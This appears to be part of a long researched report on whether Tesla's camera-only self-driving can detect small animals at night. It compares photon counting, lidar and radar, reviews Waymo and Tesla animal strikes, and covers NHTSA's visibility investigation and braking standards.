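Musk's answer to the problem in October was photon counting. A digital camera normally passes the sensor's readings through an image signal processor, which translates raw data into images (42HOW, 2022). *ILLRAW* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual steps as removing noise, filling in colours, balancing white, adjusting brightness and compressing the result. People prefer the processed pictures, but noise removal can erase fine detail in dark areas, and no later stage can recover it. A network that receives the near-raw readings still has whatever detail the sensor recorded.

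Tesla began switching its networks from processed images to photon counts years before the Robotaxi launch. In the release notes for FSD beta 10.9, reprinted in Tesla Oracle's *FSD Beta 10.9 brings improvements and paves way for further enhancements*, Tesla said its network for static objects would use "10-bit photon count streams" instead of 8-bit processed images. Ten bits can represent 1,024 levels of brightness, compared with 256 for eight bits. In a late 2022 update, Tesla moved its main object-detection network to photon-count video and retrained it with particular emphasis on poor visibility, according to Not Tesla App's *FSD Beta v10.69.3.3 Release Notes*. In the same notes, Tesla claimed a 20% gain in precision for vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists.

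Musk told investors in April 2025 that Tesla bypasses the image processor because ordinary processing washes out the image and "actually adds noise." He was answering a question about glare, fog and dust from Wells Fargo analyst Colin Langan. He said the bypass lets a car drive almost straight at the sun and see "in what appears to be the blackest of night" (transcript in Rev, *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call*, 2025).

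He published an example on 9 May 2026. According to KOCPC, it paired an ordinary picture with one that Tesla's AI had reconstructed from photon counts, in which the outlines of houses, trees and vehicles were easy to make out. Tesla North's *Tesla FSD AI Demonstrates Superhuman Vision Through Blinding Sun Glare* (2026) presented the method as a reason for Tesla to keep using only cameras. Tesla posted a video on the same subject on 10 September, according to Basenor's *Tesla Photon Count Reconstruction, Explained in 5 Points*.

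If Tesla has used photon counts for object detection since 2022, the Austin cars probably already had the method when Musk brought it up in October. This is uncertain because Tesla has rebuilt much of FSD since 2022 and has not said publicly which versions use the method. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent in July, asked which versions use it and requested a technical description and test results. Tesla had given the agency a presentation on the subject a year earlier, and its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) asked the agency to keep the material secret because competitors could use it.

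The reconstructed image is good evidence about glare and large objects but weaker evidence about a kitten. Houses and vehicles cover thousands of pixels and differ from their surroundings by much more than 10%. A network that produces a clean image from noisy data also fills in what such scenes usually contain, so an animal that is almost absent from the data might not appear in the image.

Shot noise comes from the random arrival of light, before any electronics are involved, so bypassing the image processor cannot remove it. Musk was right that processing can damage a dark image, but even a perfect processor would receive only 5 photoelectrons per pixel if that is all the lens delivered. In the worked example, even a sensor with no read noise would raise the ratio only from 2.7 to 3.6 at N = 5, and from 6.5 to 7.2 at N = 20.

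"Photon counting" is also a loose name for what Tesla does. A conventional sensor adds up charge during the exposure and measures the total, with some error. Researchers have sensors that register individual photons. *Photon-Starved Scene Inference Using Single Photon Cameras* (2021) proposed using them when a pixel may receive less than one photon and noise overwhelms a conventional camera. According to *Quanta Neural Networks* (2025), rebuilding ordinary images from their output can strain a small onboard computer by two to three orders of magnitude, so it proposes networks that operate directly on the photon detections. Nothing Tesla has published suggests that its cars carry such sensors.

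Combining frames helps more with a faint kitten. If software lines up m frames correctly, the signal grows m times and the random noise only √m times, so the signal-to-noise ratio rises by a factor of √m. Four frames would raise the ratio in the weak example from 2.7 to 5.3. Capturing them takes 0.13 seconds, during which a car at 35 mph travels about 2 metres. The kitten covers only 44 pixels through the 120° lens, so reaching a ratio of 5 at N = 5 would take about 20 frames, during which the car would travel more than 10 metres.

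Lining up the frames is the hard part, because the car is moving and the animal may be too. *Photon-Limited Object Detection Using Non-Local Feature Matching and Knowledge Distillation* (2021) handled this by searching each frame in a burst for matching features, and found the burst more informative than a single frame despite the motion. Tesla's use of photon-count video suggests that its network can also benefit from combining frames. This may be the best argument for Musk's position, though it would also apply to processed video.

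### Tests with raw images

Research from 2025 and 2026 supports the idea that raw data helps in the dark, but the gains are moderate and not automatic. Wang and colleagues compared networks trained on processed images, networks trained on plain raw data and their own method, ILLRAW. ILLRAW replaces a detector's first layer with a small module that estimates how bright each part of the scene is and treats green pixels separately from red and blue ones, because they respond differently to light. Higher scores are better, but scores from different datasets are not comparable.

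| Dataset and detector | Processed images | Plain raw data | ILLRAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| AODRaw, low light, Cascade R-CNN | 16.1 | 16.7 | 20.9 |
| AODRaw, low light, Deformable DETR | 15.2 | 18.5 | 20.1 |
| LOD, RetinaNet | 59.4 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| PascalRAW, artificially darkened, RetinaNet | not reported | 80.3 | 84.7 |

On LOD, a set of 2,230 low-light photographs, detection was slightly worse with plain raw data than with processed images. Wang and colleagues also found that the score for plain raw data on all of AODRaw fell from 18.1 to 16.8 when they left out gamma correction, a standard step that brightens dark tones. Skipping the image processor can therefore make detection worse unless engineers adapt the network to the data, which Tesla has had years to do.

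The adapted network still performed worse in low light. With the Cascade R-CNN detector, ILLRAW scored 26.7 in normal light and 20.9 in low light. The low-light score is about the same as the 21.0 that the detector achieved with ordinary processed images in normal light. The comparison between lighting conditions is only rough because the two sets of photographs show different scenes.

These cameras are quite different from Tesla's. LOD comes from a Canon EOS 5D Mark IV and AODRaw from a Sony A7M3, both with large sensors whose pixels collect more light than those of a typical car camera. *Dark-ISP* (2025) also tested on NOD, a set of about 6,700 night images from a Nikon D750 and a compact Sony RX100 VII. ROD, one of the sets in *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025), is the closest match to driving. It contains 24-bit raw images taken by day and night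 with the Sony IMX490, a sensor designed for cars.

### Why animals are harder than pedestrians

Through the 50° lens, an adult 1.7 metres tall and 25 metres away appears about 225 pixels tall and covers perhaps 9,000 pixels, 35 times as many as the kitten. At equal light and contrast, the adult's signal-to-noise ratio is about six times as high. A person lying down loses some of that advantage but is still much larger than a cat.

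Even pedestrians are hard to detect at night. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, tested automatic emergency braking in the dark on an earlier generation of cars. Some vehicles with the top daytime rating dropped one grade with high beams and two with low beams, Teslarati reported. A car that used only radar did about as well in the dark as in daylight.

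The LOD results are some evidence that small objects are harder to detect in low light. ILLRAW scored 90.1 for cars and 30.6 for bottles, and processed images gave a similar gap, 89.1 against 34.8. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because dining tables are large and scored only 38.0. Cars also have a more uniform shape and usually stand in the open. But bottles, the only objects in the set about as small as a kitten, had the lowest score with ILLRAW.

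A cat's low posture makes it harder to detect. Tesla mounts the front cameras at the top of the windscreen, about 1.4 metres above the road, so they look down on the kitten. The only background behind an animal 15 cm tall and 25 metres away is the next 3 metres of asphalt. A pedestrian's head and shoulders may stand out against a lit window or another car's headlights, but a grey kitten appears only against grey road. A crouching cat also hides its legs, and without them it looks much like a rag or a piece of tyre.

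A cat can also run out suddenly. If it comes from under a parked car at 5 metres a second, it covers 2.5 metres in the half second the example allows before the brakes take hold, so it can be in front of the car before braking begins. Neither daylight nor a better sensor would give the car much more time. Careful drivers therefore slow down beside a row of parked cars, and software can do the same.

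Small animals are also rare in the data used to train and test driving systems, and night scenes are a minority. *WTEFNet* (2025) reports that night driving makes up about 20% of BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 video clips, and about 17% of nuScenes, a set of 1,000 driving scenes. The nuScenes object categories it names include cars, pedestrians, construction vehicles and traffic cones, but no animals. *DarkDriving* (2026) provides 9,538 precisely matched pairs of day and night images, but they come from a closed test site with little traffic, and only cars are labelled. LOD's eight categories include chairs and televisions but no cats or dogs.

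Labels are another difficulty, because somebody has to mark each animal before a network can learn from it, and people also overlook grey cats in dark photographs. Pais and colleagues suspected that the labels in their real dark scenes were less accurate than those in well-lit ones. Some of the objects ILLRAW found in dark areas were missing from the dataset's labels. With matched day and night images like those in *DarkDriving*, an annotator can mark an object in the daylight picture and copy the label to the dark one, but this works only if the object stays in the same place, and cats seldom do.

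Tesla is in a better position than the academic researchers because it can collect clips from its customers' cars and create artificial ones. A Tesla executive told investors on the April 2025 call that the company was building simulations with AI-generated video. He also said the test cars in Austin could go many days without an intervention, so the engineers could not easily tell whether a new version was better or worse. A grey kitten on a dark street is rarer than most of the problems he had in mind. If a car meets one every 50,000 miles, for example, a million miles of driving gives only 20 chances to see whether it brakes in time.

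Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* warns that low light "can significantly degrade performance" and, separately, that the system may not always detect animals on the road or react to them properly. Tesla's *Self-Driving Limitations and Warnings* lists "poorly lit roadways at night" among the conditions in which the features may not work as intended. It also says the car cannot detect obstacles lower than the bumper during Summon, which moves it slowly in and out of parking spaces. Both manuals are for owners who supervise the software, not for the Robotaxi fleet.

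## Lidar and radar as the alternative, from 2019 to the October 2026 dispute

Lidar and radar detect an object by measuring its distance, so neither depends on a difference in brightness between a grey kitten and the road. Lambert wrote in the heading of an article on Musk's October post that "lidar is the answer." By then Musk had been saying for about a decade that self-driving cars should not need lidar, though his reasons had changed.

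### What Tesla removed, and when

In 2019 Musk called lidar "a fool's errand" and said that "anyone relying on lidar is doomed," Potter recalled. Tesla's cars still had a forward radar then, along with ultrasonic sensors in the bumpers, which help with parking by timing the echo of a sound pulse. Tesla stopped fitting radar in 2021 and ultrasonic sensors in 2022, according to Electrek (2026). Musk reportedly overruled some Tesla engineers who tried to persuade him to keep radar (Electrek, 2025).

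Popa noted that by 2022 Musk was calling lidar a seductive local maximum, meaning a solution that beats similar alternatives but falls short of the best one. Musk's point was that lidar brings quick early progress and then leaves a company stuck with it.

Musk went further in August 2025, two months after the Austin launch. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, had said in an interview that reaching superhuman safety with cameras alone would be very difficult in the near term, and that all of Uber's partners combined cameras with lidar, Webull reported. Musk answered on X that "lidar and radar reduce safety due to sensor contention." If those sensors disagree with the cameras, he asked, "which one wins?" In the post, which Teslarati reprinted, he added that Tesla had turned off its radars to make its cars safer. This is a stronger objection than saying the sensors waste money, because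 a sensor that makes a car less safe should be removed even if it is free.

### The case against more sensors

Older car radars show what Musk was worried about. They measured distance and speed well but height poorly, so a steel bridge over the road could produce much the same echo as a stopped lorry. A car that brakes on such a radar's signal alone will sometimes stop for bridges, but if the camera can overrule the radar, the radar adds little when the camera has missed something.

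Simple voting rules have the same problem. Suppose a camera and a radar each detect 90% of obstacles, their misses are independent, and each gives one false alarm every 1,000 miles. A car that brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle will detect 99% of obstacles but brake for nothing every 500 miles. A car that brakes only when both do will almost never brake for nothing but will detect only 81% of obstacles, fewer than either sensor alone.

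Extra sensors also take engineering time. Each needs calibration, cleaning and software, and the neural network must be trained on its data. Tesla's customers have supplied an enormous amount of camera video but no matching lidar data.

Lidar was also expensive. Units typically cost thousands of dollars in 2019, and Tesla wanted hardware it could put in every car it sold. Rivian, an American electric vehicle maker, now puts the price at "a few hundred dollars" per vehicle, according to Potter, and DSHR's Blog (2026) pointed out that lidar comes standard on most Chinese electric cars. At $300 a car, fitting it to 1.5 million cars a year would still cost $450 million.

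A robotaxi can spread the cost of lidar over far more miles than a private car. Four lidars at $300 each would add 0.6 cents a mile over 200,000 miles. Waymo's lidars probably cost more than the ones in consumer cars, but even at ten times the price they would add 6 cents a mile. Cost is therefore a weak reason to leave lidar off a Robotaxi. A stronger commercial reason may be that Musk has promised unsupervised driving to Tesla's existing customers, and that promise would be harder to believe if only the Robotaxis had lidar.

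Musk also said in his post that sensor contention was the reason "Waymos can't drive on highways." Less than three months later, on 12 November 2025, Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides to selected customers, according to News Controller's *Waymo is proving Elon Musk wrong* (2025). Its fifth-generation cars had five lidars, six radars and 29 cameras. Cars with several kinds of sensor could therefore drive on freeways, whatever had kept Waymo off them until then.

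### How a car can combine readings that disagree

Engineers do not have to decide in advance which sensor wins. They can have the software weigh each reading by how often that sensor is wrong in the current conditions. Bayes' rule gives the calculation:

odds of an obstacle = prior odds × L(camera) × L(lidar)

Each L is a likelihood ratio, the chance of getting that reading if an obstacle is there divided by the chance of getting it if the road is clear. Suppose the prior odds of a kitten at some spot on the road are 1 to 1,000. The lidar reports a small raised object there, as it would for 90% of kittens and 0.1% of empty spots, so its ratio is 900. The camera reports nothing.

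On a dark street the camera might miss half of all such kittens, so if it detects nothing, the odds of a kitten only halve. They become 0.001 × 0.5 × 900, or 0.45, which is a 31% chance. In daylight the camera might miss only 2% of them, and detecting nothing would cut the chance to just under 2%. The car should therefore slow down at night but can carry on by day, even though the sensor readings are the same. These numbers are invented, and many systems now feed the data from all the sensors into one neural network that learns the weights, but the same principle applies.

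The method works only if the assumed error rates are about right and the sensors fail for different reasons. Heavy fog can blind a camera and a lidar at the same time, and a badly calibrated sensor can make the combined estimate worse than the better sensor's reading alone. Musk's argument is most convincing on this last point. Tesla may well have improved its cars in 2021 by removing a coarse radar that it had never managed to combine well with the cameras, but that does not show that a modern lidar would make them worse.

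In August 2026, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, argued against relying on cameras alone for a much safer driverless car, because weak sensing makes improvement level off too early. He granted that people drive with only their eyes, and said cameras were a reasonable choice for matching human performance or for a driver-assistance product. He said that cameras, lidar and radar are "not backups to each other" because each contributes something different, according to Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short*. A second type of sensor also helps if a leaf covers a camera.

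Electrek cited crash records in support of Dolgov, writing that Tesla's Robotaxis had crashed about three times as often as human drivers, even with safety monitors on board. But Tesla and Waymo also differ in software, use of detailed maps and years of driverless experience, so the crash rates cannot show how much of the gap comes from the sensors.

### Eight laser points on a kitten

Lidar usually works slightly better at night than by day, because sunlight adds noise to its detector. Li Xiang, head of the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, has said he keeps the sensor because of night driving. According to CleanTechnica's *Li Auto CEO Thinks Autonomous Cars Need Lidar in China* (2025), he argued that Musk would have kept a front lidar too if he had driven on China's highways late at night. DSHR's Blog referred to examples in which the camera picture was almost useless and the lidar view was clear.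 These examples show that lidar can help when cameras see poorly, but not how often a car needs that help.

The weakness of lidar with small animals is that it takes few measurements of them. A lidar sends out pulses at fixed angles, so the gaps between them widen with distance. If neighbouring pulses are 0.1° apart both horizontally and vertically, they are 4.4 cm apart at 25 metres, the distance a car needs to stop from 35 mph. A kitten 15 cm tall and 10 cm wide then spans 3.4 rows and 2.3 columns, which gives about 8 points. In general:

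number of points = height × width / (distance × angle)²

with the angle in radians. The table applies this to the stopping distances worked out earlier for the camera. The angular spacings are plausible for car lidars but are not Waymo's specifications.

| Speed and stopping distance | Pulses 0.2° apart | Pulses 0.1° apart | Pulses 0.05° apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph, 14 m | 6 points | 25 points | 100 points |
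| 35 mph, 25 m | 2 points | 8 points | 32 points |
| 45 mph, 39 m | 1 point or none | 3 points | 13 points |
| 65 mph, 75 m | usually none | 1 point or none | 3 or 4 points |

The camera had about 260 pixels on the same kitten at 25 metres, but a single lidar point is much stronger evidence of an object than a single pixel. If a pulse from a lidar on the roof, 2 metres above the ground, hits the kitten 10 cm up, it stops 1.3 metres short of where it would have reached the road. A good lidar measures distance to within a few centimetres, so that gap is dozens of times larger than the error. In the camera example, the noise in any single pixel hid the kitten's brightness.

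A few points can still be misleading because roads are not flat. A 5 cm hump would make the echo come from about 60 cm closer. The software therefore needs several points, or several scans, to reliably detect something standing on the road. At ten scans a second, a lidar with 0.1° spacing would collect 40 or more points on the kitten in half a second, during which the car would travel nearly 8 metres.

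Dark fur matters less at this distance than near the limit of a lidar's range. Manufacturers often quote that range for a target that reflects 10% of the light. If it is 200 metres, the echo from such a target at 25 metres is 64 times as strong as the weakest echo the lidar can register. Fur that reflected a quarter as much light would still return an echo 16 times as strong as that minimum. Pulses that only clip the edge of the animal return less light.

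Lidar has a particular advantage with the road surface Musk described later in October. In the interview reported by Ghanamma, he added a detail to his usual example, describing grey tarmac "with tar seams." In a camera image, those dark strips of sealant could be mistaken for an animal. They lie flat, so lidar registers them as road.

But eight points do not show what an object is. A kitten, a crumpled bag and a strip of tyre may all produce a small cluster about 15 cm high, and the car should not brake hard for all three. The camera can help here, even if it could not have found the animal on its own. The kitten in the earlier example, at 2.7 times the noise, was lost among about 75 false detections per frame. If the lidar has already picked out one patch, the chance that noise in that patch looks as strong as the kitten is only about 1 in 300. This supports Dolgov's point that the sensors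 do different jobs, and it makes disagreement between them less of a problem than Musk suggested.

### Radar and thermal cameras

Radar is less promising for kittens, though darkness does not affect it. The strength of an echo falls with the fourth power of distance, so if a kitten reflects a hundredth as much as a person, its echo at 25 metres is as strong as a person's at about 80 metres, which a car radar can detect. Separating the kitten's echo from others is harder. At 25 metres, a radar that can distinguish directions 1° apart combines echoes from a strip 44 cm wide, and a drain cover in that strip may return a stronger echo than the kitten. The radar can distinguish a running cat from the road by its speed, but not a sitting one, because it and the road have the same speed relative to the car.

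The insurers' night braking tests, in which the radar-only car did well, used an adult-sized dummy. They are good evidence that darkness doesn't affect radar, but a poor guide to how well radar detects something as small as a cat.

Thermal cameras detect the heat that objects give off. BMW and Audi have sold night-vision systems that use them to warn drivers about pedestrians and large animals such as deer. A kitten's fur keeps in much of its heat, and asphalt in Austin can stay hot for hours after sunset, so the animal may stand out less at 9 p.m. in summer than at 3 a.m. Resolution is another limit. A sensor 640 pixels wide with a 50° view would put about 13 pixels on a kitten at 25 metres, which may be enough to detect a warm spot but not to recognise a cat.

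### Waymo at night and the death of KitKat

Waymo's sixth-generation cars have 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, according to Popa. The previous generation had 16 more cameras and one more lidar, so Waymo evidently concluded that it could use less hardware while keeping all three kinds of sensor. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice-president of onboard engineering, told Mathews (2025), in *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model*, that lidar and radar matter for safety "under all conditions." Waymo's lidar-equipped cars carry passengers through the night, but that doesn't show that a night service needs lidar.

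Waymo's cars still hit animals. On 27 October 2025, at about 11:40 p.m., a driverless Waymo in San Francisco ran over KitKat, the cat of a corner shop on 16th Street. The car, a fifth-generation Jaguar, had stopped at the kerb to pick up passengers. In its first public statement, Waymo said the cat had "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away."

Video from the shop's cameras contradicted that. Mission Local (2025) reported that KitKat had been under the car, near the front right tyre, for about 25 seconds before it moved off. Two witnesses had earlier told the outlet that he sat in front of the car for about seven seconds before going under it. A woman named Meg Brigman crouched by the front of the car and tried to coax him out, but he retreated farther underneath. She stepped back, the car pulled away, and a rear tyre struck him.

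Waymo gave the regulator a fuller account than it gave the public. NHTSA's *Report 30270-12070* (2025), which Waymo submitted in November before the video came out, describes the cat sitting partly under the car's front right corner and a pedestrian reaching for it. Waymo left the pedestrian out of its public statement to avoid seeming to blame her, spokeswoman Katherine Barna later said.

Barna also confirmed that the cars have no sensors underneath, according to The New York Times' *How Kit Kat Was Killed* (2025). The cars are supposed to have no blind spots around them, so their lidar, radar and cameras had a chance to detect KitKat while he sat in front, but not once he was fully under the car. Waymo did not say, in the filing or in the statements the Times quoted, whether the software had registered the cat before he went under the car.

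Missy Cummings, who heads George Mason University's Autonomy and Robotics Center, blamed a lack of "object permanence," the understanding that something still exists when it is out of sight. She told Mission Local that self-driving cars "don't have a memory." That is too sweeping, since tracking software commonly keeps an object in its model of the scene for a while after the sensors stop detecting it. But the car drove off with a cat underneath, so it had either never detected the cat or wrongly treated the space as clear.

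A human driver could not have seen under the car either, but might have noticed Brigman kneeling and asked what was wrong. Matthew Wansley, a law professor who studies automotive technology, told the Times that a car would probably struggle to work that out. Better night vision would not have solved this, and a Tesla with only outward-facing cameras would have had the same blind spot.

### Other strikes, and the Tesla that hit a dog

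Waymo vehicles hit two animals in Austin in September 2025, both on narrow streets lined with parked cars. At 11:34 p.m., a Waymo going 26 mph hit a cat that came out from behind a parked vehicle, according to NHTSA's *Report 30270-11840* (2025). NHTSA's *Report 30270-11698* (2025) describes the other collision, at 2:45 a.m., in which the front right tyre of a Waymo going 16 mph hit a domestic animal that emerged from in front of a parked vehicle. Lidar cannot detect objects through a parked car, so in both cases the animal may have become detectable too late for any sensor to help.

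The strike in San Francisco on 30 November is harder to explain that way. At 8:17 p.m., a Waymo going 20 mph hit a small, unleashed dog in its lane, and the dog died. Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Report 30270-13270* (2025) mentions no obstruction. On the assumptions used earlier, a car going 20 mph needs about 10 metres to stop, and at that distance even a kitten would return about 50 lidar points at 0.1° spacing. If the dog had been in plain view for long enough, the lidar should have registered it. The dog may have run out suddenly, or the software may have misjudged where it was going. Futurism reported that a passenger was not sure a human driver would have avoided it.

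Tesla's car probably did detect the animal. The account of the collision, NHTSA's *Report 13781-11787* (2026), became readable only after Tesla lifted its redactions in March 2026. At 1:08 p.m. on a day in September 2025, in daylight, a dog ran into an Austin intersection from the right, and the Robotaxi slowed and steered left. The dog kept coming and hit the bottom of the front right bumper, which pushed it into the path of a van. It was later seen running. The Robotaxi carried a safety monitor and no passengers. Since the car reacted before contact, the problem was the dog's speed and direction, and the case is not evidence about how well the car sees at night.

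Three of the four Waymo strikes described here happened after 11 p.m., the closing time of Tesla's Austin service as of October 2026. This slightly supports the idea that late hours bring more encounters with pets, but four cases are too few to establish it, and a Waymo could hit something at 2:45 a.m. only because Waymo operates at that hour.

Musk called Waymos "pet destroyers" in October 2026. Between July 2025 and July 2026, Waymo reported at least nine crashes with animals, six of them domestic, and Tesla reported one, according to Ghanamma. The raw counts seem to support Musk, but Tesla's fleet was smaller, as Ghanamma cautioned, by enough to change the conclusion. If Waymo averaged 3,000 cars over the year and each drove 150 miles a day, its fleet covered about 164 million miles, or about 18 million miles per reported animal crash.

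Tesla's Robotaxis drove 250,000 miles between late June and early November 2025, according to Electrek, and one of them hit the dog in that period. At Waymo's assumed rate, the chance of at least one strike in that distance would be about 1 in 70. This gives little reason to call Waymo worse, but it doesn't establish that Tesla is worse either, because a 95% confidence interval based on one strike runs from one every 45,000 miles to one every 10 million, and Tesla drove farther over the full year.

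Tesla reported no animal strikes by its unsupervised cars in the same twelve months, but by late July they had driven only 380,000 miles. At Waymo's rate of one strike every 18 million miles, a fleet would be expected to have 0.02 strikes over that distance. Tesla would need to drive about 55 million miles without a strike to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower.

Collisions with kittens, the kind Musk was most worried about, are also the most likely to be missing from these counts. A company can report only the strikes it knows about. A car that fails to detect a small animal before hitting it may not register the bump either, and nobody is on board to notice.

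## Regulators and lawmakers on camera vision in poor visibility, 2024 to 2026

NHTSA had been investigating Tesla's cameras in poor visibility for almost two years when Musk wrote about grey kittens. It opened the case on 17 October 2024, after four crashes in which cars using FSD drove into sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian and another reportedly injured someone. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) estimated that the investigation covered 2.4 million vehicles.

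### What NHTSA is investigating

On 18 March 2026 NHTSA moved the case from its first stage to an engineering analysis, which normally comes before any recall request. By then it had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal. The case now covered 3.2 million vehicles, a third more than before, including 2025 and 2026 models, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

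NHTSA had also narrowed the suspected defect. In 2024 it examined whether FSD reacted properly to poor visibility in general. In 2026 it concentrated on Tesla's degradation detection system, software that is supposed to recognise when the cameras are impaired and warn the driver. Tesla developed the system in 2021, when it began to drop radar. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more such crashes, and in each of those FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

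Tesla began work on an update to the system on 28 June 2024, a day after it filed its report on the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also suspected more crashes than Tesla had reported, because gaps in Tesla's data and labelling prevented the company from identifying them consistently.

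NHTSA's July 2026 letter to Tesla contains 24 requests, several about the trade-off between missed hazards and false alarms. The agency asked how often Tesla's software for detecting impaired cameras is right and wrong, and whether changes meant to reduce unnecessary braking had caused FSD to miss more real hazards. Another request concerned a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. The agency also asked whether several public statements were accurate, including Musk's claim that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions."

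One request is about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla had handed over earlier in the investigation. NHTSA considered it relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of using only cameras, and asked for the tests and internal messages behind it. The title alone doesn't show what Tesla's engineers found or whether their findings apply to its current cameras.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of them, including those on photon counting and "Radar Saves Us", to 23 September, nine days before Musk's post. No recall or decision to close the investigation had appeared in public reports by the end of November.

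### Whether darkness counts as poor visibility

Darkness by itself is mostly outside the investigation. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) defined reduced visibility as circumstances "that the vehicle cannot clear", such as particles in the air or light shining into the camera. In a footnote, the agency explained that a car may clear darkness with its headlights, as it may clear rain with its wipers. It kept the footnote in its July 2026 letter.

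The word "may" means the definition could cover a street so dark that headlights are not enough. A night crash also falls within the definition if fog or glare from oncoming headlights caused it. But low beams reach a kitten 25 metres ahead, so under this definition the car's headlights have probably overcome the darkness, even if the kitten still blends into the asphalt.

The agency also asked Tesla for the greatest distances at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear, well-lit conditions and in fog, smoke and glare. It did not ask for those distances in darkness. That request would have required Tesla to provide something close to the figure missing from the debate over Musk's post.

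Glare and fog spoil much of the image, so FSD may lose track of even a car directly ahead. In Musk's example, by contrast, the camera may be working normally and the image may be good except for one faint animal, so a degradation detector could work perfectly and still give no warning. The investigation is therefore good evidence that Tesla's cameras have trouble in some conditions, but weak evidence about how well they detect pets at night.

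### Whether the investigation covers the Austin cars

The engineering analysis does not cover unsupervised Robotaxis. The July letter limits it to FSD Beta and FSD Supervised, the versions for car owners, and counts a crash only if one of them was engaged during the crash or shortly before. The suspected defect also depends on there being a driver who could respond to a warning. Without one, a Robotaxi with impaired cameras would have to slow down, stop or refuse the trip.

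NHTSA sent Tesla a separate request, *Information Request ID PE24031-02* (2025), six weeks before the Austin launch, under the number of the visibility case. The agency asked how Tesla would keep Robotaxis safe in glare, fog, dust, rain and snow, but again did not list darkness. It also asked whether Tesla would handle a ride that began in such conditions differently from one that ran into them on the way.

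Another question in that letter was what limits Tesla planned to put on the service, including on the time of day, and whether each was mainly for safety. A frank answer would have explained why the service originally closed at midnight, but not why Tesla cut the closing time to 10 p.m. more than a year later. Bloomberg Law's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025) reported that after a follow-up letter in July 2025, Tesla replied in meetings and asked for confidentiality, and that no public version of the reply was available.

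The agency has since opened two cases about the Robotaxis themselves, neither of which is about how well the cars see in the dark. On the day of the Cybercab's commercial launch, NHTSA opened an audit, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), to examine how Tesla had certified that a car without pedals or a steering wheel met federal safety standards. In October, NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) listed the Robotaxi as a separate product.

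### Night braking tests without animals

Federal rules will require new cars to brake automatically for pedestrians in the dark, but not for pets. In 2024 NHTSA adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, which requires automatic emergency braking on light vehicles. The systems must detect pedestrians "in both daylight and darkness", according to an agency statement quoted in Aftermarket News' *NHTSA Issues New Standard for Automatic Emergency Braking*. Perez (2026) reported in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that they must brake at up to 90 mph when a collision with a vehicle ahead is likely and at up to 45 mph for a pedestrian.

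The test targets are dummy vehicles and people. The night tests use an adult-sized dummy, once with low beams and once with high beams. A child-sized dummy is used only in daylight, in a scenario where it runs out from behind parked cars. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (Federal Register, 2024) corrected an error in that scenario but did not add an animal target.

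A car could pass every night test and still fail to detect a kitten, which is far smaller than the adult test dummy. To guard against false alarms, the standard also includes two tests in which the car must not brake hard, including one where it drives over a steel plate. Manufacturers can therefore fail if their cars brake too readily, but they get no credit if their cars stop for something small.

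On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. Tests of 2025 models suggested that current systems do not consistently avoid collisions at high speed or in low light, according to the agency's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected." Many of those systems combine a camera with radar, so the results cannot be attributed to cameras alone, but they show that braking for a full-sized adult at night remained difficult for some manufacturers.

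Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) called the delay unnecessary because about 90% of new cars already have some form of automatic braking. The group found the delay especially hard to understand while the government was speeding up approval of driverless cars, which depend on the same ability. NHTSA would presumably reply that a car can have automatic braking and still fail the rule's tests. The delay was still a proposal, open to public comment for 60 days after publication.

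### Struck pets in the crash data

NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. The data include at least some struck pets. Waymo reported striking KitKat and other animals, and Tesla reported striking the dog in Austin.

Those reports do not show that companies must report every such collision. In the visibility investigation, NHTSA defined a crash as an impact with another road user, such as a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, or with property that causes damage, injury or death. American law generally treats a pet as its owner's property, so killing one would seem to qualify, but a stray cat is a less clear case. If the order defines a crash the same way, companies have some discretion over which animals to report.

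The order also requires less reporting on cars with a driver. Under the version in force from June 2025, companies had to report driver-assistance crashes only if they were fairly serious, for example if someone died or went to hospital or an airbag inflated. A cat killed by a customer's Tesla on FSD would normally not appear in the data, so the public cannot use it to estimate how often the cameras on Tesla's millions of customer cars miss animals at night.

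Redactions make the existing reports less useful. According to Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, Tesla blacked out the reasons in its reports on two fatal crashes in which its cars had stopped in live traffic lanes. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) raised the same concern about federal crash records in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*. A letter from Senator Markey's office also pointed out that poor mobile coverage or damage to a car's communications can prevent Tesla from recording a crash, which matters most when the crash is severe.

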